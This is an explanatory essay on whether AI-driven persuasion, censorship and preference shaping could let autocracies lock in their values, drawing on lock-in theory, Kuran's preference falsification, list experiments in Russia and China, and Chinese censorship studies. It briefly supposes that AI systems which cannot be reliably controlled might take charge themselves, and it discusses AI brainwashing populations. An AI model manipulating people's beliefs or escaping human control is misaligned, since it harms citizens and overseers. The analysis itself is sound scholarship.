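# Could AI Entrench Regimes by Reshaping What Citizens Believe and Want?

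## What is value lock-in, and how could shaping people's preferences lead to it?

Value lock-in is a lasting narrowing of the values that powerful people and institutions might ever hold. The term comes from philosophers and AI researchers who study the very long-term future. Much of their worry concerns dictatorship, because a regime with advanced AI might last so long that its values would never give way to others. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people living under a dictatorship after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would probably support their leader, because someone would have designed them to. Readers tend to imagine instead that the population would secretly hate its rulers. MacAskill adds that a ruler who could be certain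 of the people's support would not need to watch or police anyone.

By "designed", MacAskill mostly means beings who do not exist yet, namely AIs whose makers choose their preferences and perhaps, one day, children whose parents or rulers do the same. A regime would instead have to change people who are already alive, using schools, media and chatbots, and there is evidence on how well that works.

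### Beliefs, preferences and lock-in

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the economy is growing. A preference is what a person wants or values, such as one-party rule over elections. Someone who backs the government because she thinks it has doubled wages may stop when she sees the real figures, though her preferences haven't changed. But someone who backs it because she thinks ordinary people shouldn't choose their rulers will not care much about the figures.

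Preference shaping means deliberately changing what people want, either directly or by controlling the information they use to form their views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems alter their users' preferences, lists forms that most societies accept, such as moral education that instils fairness and tolerance, or public health work against smoking. No clean test separates honest argument from manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that the selective use of facts could count as either. Every school shapes preferences, so doing this is not enough to condemn a regime. Whether it leads to lock-in depends on whether people could later change their minds again.

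Entrenchment means that a regime becomes harder to remove over years or decades. Value lock-in is a far larger claim. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper describes "global value lock-in" as an event before which powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The paper is concerned with periods of at least millions of years, though a few centuries would be bad enough.

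The definition covers only powerful actors. Ordinary citizens' preferences therefore matter only to the extent that citizens can pressure their rulers through votes, strikes or the threat of revolt. If they can't, a regime could convert every citizen to its values without making those values any more secure.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in differently. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which for him happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who has the ability to make a change, and MacAskill's designed subjects show the difficulty. Nothing physically stops them from throwing out their ruler, but they never will. It is hard to say whether change is "almost impossible" for such people, whereas under a definition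 based on probabilities, the regime's values are clearly locked in. The inventors of that definition admit that it does not distinguish a leader who rashly fixes his current opinions for ever from a society that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind. MacAskill also concedes that it has no precise threshold, since nobody has settled how much uncertainty has to disappear.

(A narrower use of the term is also in circulation. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), "value lock-in" refers to individual users whose AI assistants hold them to preferences they had in the past. No regime need be involved.)

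### From persuasion to stable ideologies

Writers on AI risk connected persuasion with lock-in before most people had used a chatbot. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that the balance between them would shift only modestly. He still thought that ideologies equipped with such tools would become better at keeping their adherents and winning new ones. If every ideology had equally good tools, he wrote, the balance between ideologies might not change, but he doubted that access would be equal. Access would be extremely unequal in an autocracy that controls its own internet.

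A year later, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She starts from the observation that people generally want to fix their ideology in place and impose it on others. Much of what stops them is that ideas pass imperfectly from parent to child and from believer to convert. Highly persuasive AI could remove this obstacle, and she names stable authoritarianism as one possible outcome. She thought the whole problem was perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard worry that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended.

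Barnes also defined "highly competent" persuasion: after being warned that an AI may lie and fake its evidence, and then talking to it for as long as they like, about half of people trust it above their other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30% odds to each of two milder products: a companion with as much influence on someone's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and an assistant that people trust over their friends and allow to filter their news. She called the numbers "very made-up".

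The phrase "for the next few days" matters in that test because, as Barnes points out, an AI does not have to persuade anyone permanently in one sitting, as long as it persuades them to come back before the effect wears off. An experiment in which opinions drift back after a month is therefore much stronger evidence against the lasting influence of one-off propaganda than against that of a tool people consult every day.

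Most of her evidence suggested that people are hard to persuade with existing methods. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Where studies found that propaganda had worked, its effects were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. But people had usually seen little of it, such as a few minutes of television a week.

Percentage points measure the change in the share of people who hold a view, so a rise in support for a government from 50% to 54% is four points. Many studies instead use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.1 SD moves the average answer by 2.5. The share of people this moves past a given threshold depends on where the threshold is. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves about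 4% of people past the midpoint, but only about 1% past a threshold that 5% had already passed.

Kokotajlo replied in a comment on Barnes's post that she had put too much weight on exotic chatbots. He described a more ordinary scenario in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, because one censor with good software can do work that once took hundreds, and makes propaganda twice as effective by helping propagandists tailor it. He reasoned that censorship and propaganda help ideologies spread and resist drift, so the ideologies with the best tools would gain ground and become more dogmatic and more stable. The figures were illustrations, and he said he had no well-developed model. He asked for research tracking the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time. That research is worth doing because his scenario only assumes that cheaper censorship would make ideologies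 more stable.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a much stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that an AI that used information about someone, gathered over years, to shape their opinions could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology, and could keep them loyal under a level of repression that most populations would rebel against. He cites "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis", the delusions that some users develop in long conversations with chatbots, as early signs of this. These suggest that chatbots can strongly influence some people, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can control the outcome. Barnes had already remarked that convincing people of one chosen belief looks much harder than producing the sort of delusion to which damaged or drugged brains are already prone.

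### Silencing, misleading and converting

A regime can keep a population quiet without changing what anyone wants. The simplest way is to silence people through fear of punishment and censorship, which means removing information, blocking it or making it harder to reach. Critics still hold their opinions, but they can no longer reach an audience. AI helps mainly by making this kind of control cheap. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance, along with algorithms that censor at scale.

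Misleading people about one another works differently, because it changes what they believe about their neighbours without changing what they want. Suppose that 70% of a city would prefer elections, but each of them thinks that only 10% do. Nobody marches, because nobody expects others to join. A government can encourage this mistake by astroturfing, which means organising messages that falsely appear to come from ordinary citizens. Silencing critics encourages it too, since people who never hear criticism may conclude that there is none.

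Converting people means getting them to want what the regime wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes treated this as a distinct form of power. He writes that the powerful may avert conflict by "getting others to want what they want them to want" (Lukes, 2012). He argues that this power is hard to detect because, when everyone acquiesces, an observer who looks only for open or hidden conflict cannot tell whether the consensus is genuine or a product of power.

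Citizens may therefore look equally quiet whether they are afraid to speak, wrongly believe that their neighbours support the regime, or have been brought to support it themselves. Fear keeps them quiet only as long as the regime enforces silence. If a crowd turns up to protest and stays, people who misjudged their neighbours can discover their mistake in an afternoon, but people who have come to support the regime would go home. Only this last group would let a ruler dismiss the secret police, as MacAskill imagines.

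Routes other than conversion could also lead to lock-in. *What is lock-in* summarises Ord's three kinds of permanent dystopia: a small group enforces its wishes on everyone else, people dislike their world but cannot coordinate to change it, or people want their world and are misguided. These correspond roughly to the three routes. One route can also lead to another. Barnes suspects that many professed beliefs are really signals of group membership, but that the more people profess something for show, the more likely others are to take it seriously and act on it.

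### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case that preference shaping could lead to value lock-in needs all of the following to be true.

1. AI changes what people say about the regime, or what they privately think of it.
2. The change lasts.
3. It removes a real threat to the regime.
4. The regime keeps control of the tools.
5. The result survives changes of leader, generation and technology.

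Social or political pressure can lead people to publicly express views they don't hold, which is called preference falsification. In the most hopeful of Barnes's scenarios, state propaganda is so transparent that citizens repeat the party line in public but believe none of it. A regime might still gain something from that, but it would not have the willing subjects in MacAskill's claim.

A change in people's preferences can last because they hold the new preferences deeply or because the regime keeps reinforcing them. Reinforcement through daily contact with a chatbot may be easier than instilling deeply held preferences, but it makes the regime dependent on the chatbot. An outage, a leak or a foreign rival could then undo the change.

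Changing people's opinions removes a threat to a regime only if those people could help bring it down. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who run the state and prevent uprisings, and who can desert. If the threat comes from generals, changing farmers' opinions does little to reduce it, except insofar as soldiers come from farming families. An army of loyal machines would protect a ruler from both generals and crowds, so he would not need anyone's approval. Lock-in might still happen then, but preference shaping would not be the cause.

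Of these steps, writers disagree most sharply about control of the tools. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they govern by threatening people, they cannot threaten an autonomous machine, and automation will leave more of their citizens redundant and disaffected. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that with enough time and effort, developers could make AI reliably follow its owner's intentions. Both views are forecasts. If AI systems cannot be reliably controlled, they might end up in charge themselves, which could be worse than a dictatorship.

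The same three authors also collect reasons why past governments did not survive change. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They contrast this with an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years without ageing. New technology can unsettle values too, as the printing press did when it helped to spread Protestantism. Their solution to such instability is institutions run by AGI, and MacAskill adds designed populations. Neither is a way of persuading people who are already alive.

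All five conditions may be unlikely to hold together, even if each step is likely. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be about one in three; at 50% each, it would be about 3%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and the conditions are not independent, because a single advance in AI could make several of them more likely at once.

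Entrenchment requires less, since a regime could gain some decades without the last step. MacAskill thinks decades might be enough to start with. In what he calls "lock-in escape velocity," leaders secure ten years in power, use them to secure twenty more, then forty, and so on. If the doubling holds, ten stages add up to more than 10,000 years, and a regime with a 10% chance of falling in each stage would have about a 35% chance of surviving them all. If each stage adds only another ten years, the same odds cover a single century. Nearly everything therefore depends on whether one period of control lets a regime secure a longer one. MacAskill's example of long persistence is the American founders, whose values have lasted some 250 years in modified form, but they were not running a dictatorship.

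## How much of the support for autocratic regimes is real?

Polls in autocracies often show levels of support that elected leaders rarely reach. When asked directly, around 90% of Chinese citizens say they support the Communist Party, and in early 2015, 87% of Russians said they supported Vladimir Putin. If those answers are sincere, both governments already have something like the willing subjects that MacAskill describes, without having needed advanced AI. But if many respondents are lying out of caution, both governments may be easier to bring down than they look.

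### Why revolutions take people by surprise

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why hardly anyone had foreseen the French Revolution, the fall of the Russian tsar in 1917 or the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

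Kuran's explanation is that people who wanted the Shah gone had been hiding it, even from one another. In his model, each person decides what to say in public by weighing reputation against integrity. Siding openly with the government or the opposition brings rewards, such as comradeship and social support, which grow with the number of people already on that side. But pretending is psychologically uncomfortable, and more so the further what someone says is from what they think. People ignore any effect they might have on who governs, because one voice among millions changes almost nothing. Someone who hates the government may therefore keep praising it until enough others have spoken out, and then join them.

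A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person will join. In a 1991 article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran illustrated the idea with a group of ten people whose thresholds, as shares of the group, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests whatever happens. That makes 10% of the group, but everyone else needs at least 20%, so the first person protests alone.

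Now suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20% becomes a little braver or angrier, and her threshold falls to 10%. She joins the first protester, which raises the share protesting to 20%. That is enough to bring out the third person, who brings out the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

The group's average threshold has fallen only from 47% to 46%, so someone who knew only the average would have had no warning. The result also depends on everyone else's exact threshold. If the third person had needed 30% instead of 20%, the same change would have produced a protest of two. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe how the sociologist Mark Granovetter demonstrated this earlier by drawing groups of 100 people at random from the same imaginary population. The groups had nearly identical average thresholds,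 but their protests stopped growing at very different sizes.

Discontent can also grow for years without showing. Kuran compares societies in which everyone publicly supports the government. He defines a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift to the opposition minus the share of people who must be thought to be openly opposed before the shift begins. In one society, the shift would begin once people believed that more than 50% were openly against the government, and the opposition would then grow to 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, 20% of people privately want everything the opposition wants, and a belief that just over 15% had come out against the government would bring out everybody, so the potential is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Nobody is protesting in either society. In this model, a change in private opinion can prepare the way for a revolution,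 but only a change in the rewards for speaking out, or in what people believe about one another, can start one.

Kuran gave the Arab Spring as an example in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk. The uprising in Tunisia began after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. According to Kuran, tens of earlier cases had led to nothing, but this one was on video and enough Tunisians identified with him.

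All this makes the theory much easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Kuran accepts this, and his 1991 article predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people. The theory also doesn't imply that revolutions will be common. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test Kuran's explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare. Kuran's model is also very simple. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay on Kuran's work and on military coups, points out that threshold models usually allow people only to support or oppose, though most people in a crisis try to do neither. The models also have no memory, so a movement can't gather momentum, and they assume that everyone responds to the whole crowd, though people mostly watch those around them.

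*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) uses a different model, which suggests that self-censorship can last. An authority adjusts its punishments while citizens decide how much of their dissent to show. Against some populations, the authority ends up tolerating almost no dissent yet punishing hardly anyone, because people censor themselves. Bolder populations hold out longer, and the extra time grows more than proportionally with boldness. But no population in the model can hold out forever if the punishments keep getting harsher. Kuran's theory shows how a frightened population could overthrow its rulers, but it doesn't imply that the population eventually will.

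### How a list experiment works

To know whether a regime is in this position, researchers have to find out the real views of people who have reason to lie about them. The usual method is the list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones.

Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and report how many they agree with. People in the second see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Someone in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they support the president, because they could mean any two of the four. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2. Because the groups were assigned at random, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement,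 so about 70% of people support the president. If 90% said they did when asked directly, the gap of 20 percentage points is an estimate of preference falsification.

Answers are not private when people agree with all or none of the statements on the longer list. Someone who agrees with none, for example, reveals that they don't support the president. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

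The method is also imprecise, because differences in how people answer the harmless statements add noise to the estimate. Suppose 2,000 people take part, half in each group, and the standard deviation of their counts is 0.8 for the short list and 0.9 for the long one. The estimate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of 2 points. To match that, the list experiment would need almost fourteen times as many people, so a typical study can detect widespread lying but may miss a modest amount.

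Careless answers bias list experiments towards 50%, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Someone who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, a difference of 0.5. If 94% of people sincerely support a leader and a fifth of respondents click at random, the list experiment will produce an estimate of about 85%, and researchers may conclude that 9% of the population is lying when nobody is. Researchers can discard answers from people who finish suspiciously fast, or run a placebo test by repeating the experiment on a subject nobody has reason to lie about.

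### Putin's popularity

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) estimated Putin's support using several list experiments run in Russia in early 2015, a year after the annexation of Crimea. The estimates were about 80%, within ten points of the support Russians reported when asked directly.

Even that small gap may not have come from lying. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, the researchers describe a placebo test that added Fidel Castro to a list of three other foreign leaders, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela. Russians have no reason to hide their opinion of Castro, yet the list experiment put his support at 51%, nine points below the 60% who expressed it directly. The researchers call this artificial deflation, meaning that the method itself produces estimates that are too low. Careless answering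 can't be the whole cause, because about 90% of respondents would have had to answer at random to lower the figure that much. Some of the gap may be due to chance, but it was as large as the gap for Putin, so the experiments gave little reason to think that Russians were lying about him.

The same team repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022, a period that includes the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Taken at face value, the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) would make Putin 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls suggested. Placebo tests again complicated that reading, and the researchers concluded that his true support was considerably more uncertain than it had seemed in 2015. Subtracting the nine points from the Castro list would leave a gap of 1 to 11 points, though nobody knows whether the same correction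 applies to a different leader several years later. Even a 20-point gap would mean that most of the support Russians express is sincere.

### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found a much larger gap in China. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. They asked about the regime directly and then repeated the questions as list experiments.

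| Statement | Agreed when asked directly (June) | Estimate from the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

The contrast is sharper for their question about protest. In June, 64% of respondents said openly that they would not protest against the government. Of those, 92% said they supported its policies, and only 8%, or about 5% of all respondents, said they were afraid. The list experiments suggested that nearly 40% of people stay away from protests out of fear. If that is right, the great majority of them don't admit it when asked directly.

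The article gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. Both figures are far above the average of 14 points found in a review of 21 studies of authoritarian regimes. Careless answers cannot explain this gap, since about 60% of respondents would have had to click at random to bring Xi's support down from 94% to 67%. The researchers also dropped the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and got much the same results when they left out people who seemed inattentive.

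They describe their estimates as an upper limit on the Party's true support, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either. As evidence, they note that support in the table is highest for the statement that names Xi and lower for those that implicate the leadership less directly. But the direct answers follow the same order, and people may like Xi more than they like the system. The Castro result also suggests that the method may understate support. If it lowered Xi's figure by nine points, his true support would be 74 to 79%. The claim of an upper limit is therefore too strong, although the gap looks real.

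Most other list experiments in China have produced similar figures. Hickel's *Support for government in China* includes estimates of 62% for trust in national leaders, 66% for confidence in the national government and 77% for support of the central government. The exception is an experiment that Wenfang Tang added to a large face-to-face survey in 2013, in which estimated trust in the national government was only four points lower than under direct questioning. Carter and her colleagues doubt that respondents felt anonymous in it. Tang's harmless items included checkable facts, such as whether a person attends a sports match every week, and interviewers in such surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers.

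Some researchers doubt that fear distorts Chinese surveys much. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which telling people that a survey had links to the Communist Party did not make their answers more politically correct. This could be because people weren't afraid, or because they already assumed that the Party can read any survey, so the announcement told them nothing new. The paper itself measures reticence by how much more often people decline to answer questions about the regime than other political questions. This is a sensible way to count people who avoid answering, but it misses those who give false answers.

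Psychologists also use the implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links the word "government" with pleasant or unpleasant words. Reactions that take a fraction of a second are hard to fake. But Carter and her colleagues argue that a lifetime of caution might teach people to make the approved link quickly, so a quick positive response could reflect fear rather than affection.

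Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang (2016) avoided many of these problems because they did not have to create the fear themselves. In 2006 the Party purged its leader in Shanghai during a national survey, so some residents answered before the news and others after it. Jiang and Yang measured both the support people expressed and the support they seemed to feel. After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose sharply while actual support fell by a similar amount, so anyone relying on ordinary poll questions would have concluded that the purge made the Party more popular. People who had access to other sources of information and were vulnerable to political punishment falsified their support the most. However, the measure of actual support is inferred from people's other answers, and the study covers one event in one city.

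The Chinese and Russian results differ too much for any single correction to turn an autocracy's approval rating into a true one. But in both countries, the list experiments suggest that a majority, or close to it, supports the government without being forced to say so. This is considerably less support than the polls show, but considerably more than we would expect if the population secretly hated its rulers.

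### When people misjudge one another

Kuran's theory holds only if people both hide their own views and misjudge everyone else's. A list experiment tests only whether they hide their views. Some of the best evidence that people misjudge others' views comes from Saudi Arabia, but it is not about support for the regime.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and asked them, anonymously, whether women should be able to work outside the home. About 87% agreed. The men then guessed what share of the others in their session had agreed, and the average guess was 63%. Many of them lived in the same neighbourhoods and knew one another socially, so they were underestimating support among their own acquaintances.

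The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure, then offered all the men the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Among the informed men, 32% signed up, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The share working outside the home differed by only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

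The men learned one number about their neighbours, and some of them then acted on a view they already held. Nobody had tried to persuade them that women should work. In his 1995 book, quoted in *Power Lies Trembling*, Kuran reports a similar error about race in the United States. In a 1970s study, 18% of white Americans favoured segregation, but 47% believed that most white people did.

The size of the Saudi effect is weak evidence of how people in Tehran or Moscow would react to an accurate poll, because a Saudi man who signed his wife up risked some gossip, while someone who joins a protest because of an encouraging poll may go to prison. A government can also try to keep the opposition from gaining momentum by making its own side look bigger, for instance with fake supporters. The Saudi experiment mainly shows that people who meet all the time can still be wrong about what the others think,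 and that correcting the mistake can matter even when nobody's own opinion changes.

People's sincere preferences can also depend on what they think others believe. In another Russian experiment, people who received unfavourable information about Putin's popularity then expressed less support for him, and a list experiment found no sign that they were faking the change. Some of Putin's real support therefore seems to depend on the impression that he is popular. This blurs Kuran's distinction between private and public preferences, which critics had already attacked. Reviewing Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, in The New Republic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that nobody forms political views in isolation, and that what people say in public is sometimes closer to what they believe on reflection, as may be true of a racist who is ashamed of his racism.

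### What a regime gains from sincere support

In Kuran's ten-person example, nine people eventually become ready to protest. If the government then frightens everyone, so that each threshold rises by ten points, even the boldest person waits for somebody else and nobody protests. But all nine still want to, and they may all protest if the fear lifts for a day. If the government instead wins the sincere support of any five of the ten, so that they would never join, no protest can exceed five people, however brave the rest become.

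A regime gains more from converting citizens than from silencing them, because silence depends on the expectation of punishment, which can fail suddenly, as it did in East Germany in October 1989. Large crowds gathered during a visit by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the police responded with restraint, and television pictures showed other East Germans how many people were discontented and how hesitant the state had become. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The economist Jared Rubin argues that large shocks are especially likely to set off a cascade when people have been falsely declaring loyalty to an oppressive government. He applied the argument to protests against austerity in developing countries since the 1970s.

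Kuran observes that new revolutionary governments always begin campaigns of repression and indoctrination, and that the targets include people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that the new leaders do this because they have just seen how fast a government's support can vanish, and fear that a counter-revolution would be equally hard to stop once it started.

Silence alone may also change people's beliefs if it lasts long enough. Someone who has to praise a policy every day may come to believe in it, because disagreeing with everyone around you is unpleasant. Kuran thinks the effect is larger between generations. Parents who never criticise the regime aloud pass on only what they felt safe to say, and their children grow up without hearing the objections. As Sunstein writes in his review in The New Republic, ideas that were "unthinkable" may eventually become "unthought".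 Kuran's main example is the Indian caste system, which many people at the bottom came to regard as fair, partly because for centuries almost nobody dared to say otherwise in public. He expects the effect to be strongest in closed societies without open dissenters, and on subjects that people know about mainly from others. It would probably be weaker on things people experience directly, such as empty shops.

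A regime doesn't have to convert everyone equally. In Kuran's model, a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region. Officers misjudge one another too. According to *Power Lies Trembling*, which draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's research on coups, nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove President Acheampong in 1978, but they could not all meet without him for fear of arousing suspicion. Then he sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

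Sincere support can fade, and a long recession may destroy it without any bandwagon. Kuran told Mounk that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power in Turkey by appealing to religious voters who had long hidden their preferences, and that his genuine support grew at first. As his rule became repressive, Kuran says, religiosity in Turkey fell massively. But sincere support usually declines over years, which gives a government some time to respond if it can detect the decline even though its citizens have reason to mislead it.

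Fear can also last a long time. In 1989 Kuran cited the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that even a hopelessly inefficient government can usually survive if its ruling elite doesn't split, with Albania and North Korea as examples. Communist rule in Albania was over by 1992, but North Korea's government is still in power, under its founder's grandson.

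## How does censorship affect what people know and believe?

China runs the largest censorship operation in the world, but it leaves gaps that anyone with a little time or money can use. In 2015, a student in Beijing could read almost any foreign newspaper by installing cheap software, and the authorities would probably have left her alone, but very few students did this. The gaps have let researchers study both what the censors remove and what happens to people who read it anyway.

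### What Chinese censors remove

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, examined what the Chinese government tries hardest to hide. The researchers collected more than 3.6 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Censors worked mostly by hand and usually took up to a day to delete a post, so the researchers' software had time to save a copy. It then checked repeatedly to see which posts had disappeared.

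The censors removed about 13% of all posts. They removed a larger share of posts on the topics in the study, which people were already discussing widely, but political sensitivity made surprisingly little difference. They removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and 16% on the least sensitive, such as a popular video game.

King and his colleagues compared two explanations for censorship. If censors are protecting the government's reputation, they should remove criticism. If they are trying to stop people from organising, they should remove posts about protests and other gatherings, including posts that side with the government. The researchers found 87 sudden surges in posts about a topic and identified the event that caused each one. They then compared the share of posts that censors removed during each surge with the share removed at other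 times. For events that had brought people together, or might do so, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

People could discuss rising food and electricity prices, for example. But censors removed posts about a rush to buy salt, which began after the Fukushima nuclear accident when a rumour spread that the iodine in salt protects against radiation. They also removed praise on a local website for an environmental campaigner, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government supported him. Censors also removed pornography and criticism of themselves, which were the main exceptions to the pattern.

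This method missed posts that websites blocked before publication, so the same researchers wrote their own. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), they opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts about 2013 news events. They randomly chose which events each account would write about and whether it would side with the government. Posts about protests and similar events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news. Criticising the government made no clear difference, even when the post named a leader.

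Two thirds of the sites also used software that held some posts back for checking, probably by looking for keywords. It held back 40% of the researchers' posts, and 63% of those never appeared, which is about a quarter of everything they submitted. But the software was bad at finding what the government wanted removed, so people had to correct its mistakes. If anything, it held back more posts that supported the government than posts that opposed it, because both kinds contain the same words. When the researchers set up a website in China to see how the system worked, they were advised to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and from this they estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. A language model can now do much of that reading, so Kokotajlo's scenario of censorship becoming a hundred times cheaper is at least plausible for this part of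 the work.

King and colleagues think the government tolerates criticism because it is useful. If complaints show that a local official is making people angry, the leadership can replace him before protests start. On Kuran's theory, news of a protest is more dangerous to the government than a complaint, because readers learn from it that other people are ready to act.

Neither study can show how many people were too frightened to write anything. Both date from around the time Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012, so they may not describe censorship today. Censors may also apply stricter rules to the news media. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research arguing that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang list government corruption among the most heavily censored topics of 2016.

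### Fear, friction and flooding

Chinese censors can't delete articles from foreign newspapers, so the government blocks many of the newspapers' websites with a system known as the Great Firewall. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a computer abroad. According to Chen and Yang, such tools were free or cost up to $25 a month when their research began, and no law explicitly regulated them. Yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

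In her book *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that the gaps in censorship are deliberate. She divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for spreading or reading certain information. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach. Flooding means publishing large amounts of other material, which distracts or confuses people or buries what they might have found.

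Fear draws attention to whatever the government wants to hide. *Censorship in China*, the South China Morning Post's review of the book, reports Roberts's finding that censorship makes people more likely to keep posting about the subject. Friction is easier to overlook. In an interview for Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts explains that friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making it obvious that censorship has affected them. A page that won't load could just have a technical fault, and a Chinese website usually offers something similar.

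Roberts compares friction to a tax. Suppose 100 people want to read a banned article, but 90 would search for no more than a minute and the other ten would search for an hour. An obstacle that takes five minutes to get around stops the 90. A perfect block would also stop the other ten, but it would cut off businesses that rely on foreign websites. Chen and Yang note that the government shuts down some of the cheaper VPNs during the annual meeting of parliament, so it evidently could block more during the rest of the year.

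The South China Morning Post's review also says that most Chinese internet users don't know the Great Firewall exists. But friction can deter people even when they know about the censorship. In Chen and Yang's research, fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of internet censorship, yet most students hadn't tried to get around it. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject adds the same kind of friction, because the user has to look elsewhere.

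### What students did with an uncensored internet

Chen and Yang tested the effect of removing this friction. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, without mentioning that the study would involve tools for getting around censorship. They set aside 331 who already had such a tool and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to groups. About two thirds of these received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools available. Including the existing users, 1,372 students completed the final survey in April 2017, so summaries of the study give its size as either 1,800 or 1,400.

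The researchers also encouraged about two thirds of the students, some with access and some without, to read foreign news during the first four months. They sent newsletters describing foreign outlets for two months, then ran four quizzes over the next two. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

Free access alone achieved very little. Only 55% of the students who received it without encouragement activated the subscription, whereas 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Regular users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but about half of that time went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5% of these students regularly visited a foreign news site. The researchers couldn't see what students read on the big platforms,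 but time on foreign sites didn't increase when sensitive news broke, as it might have if students had been following the news there.

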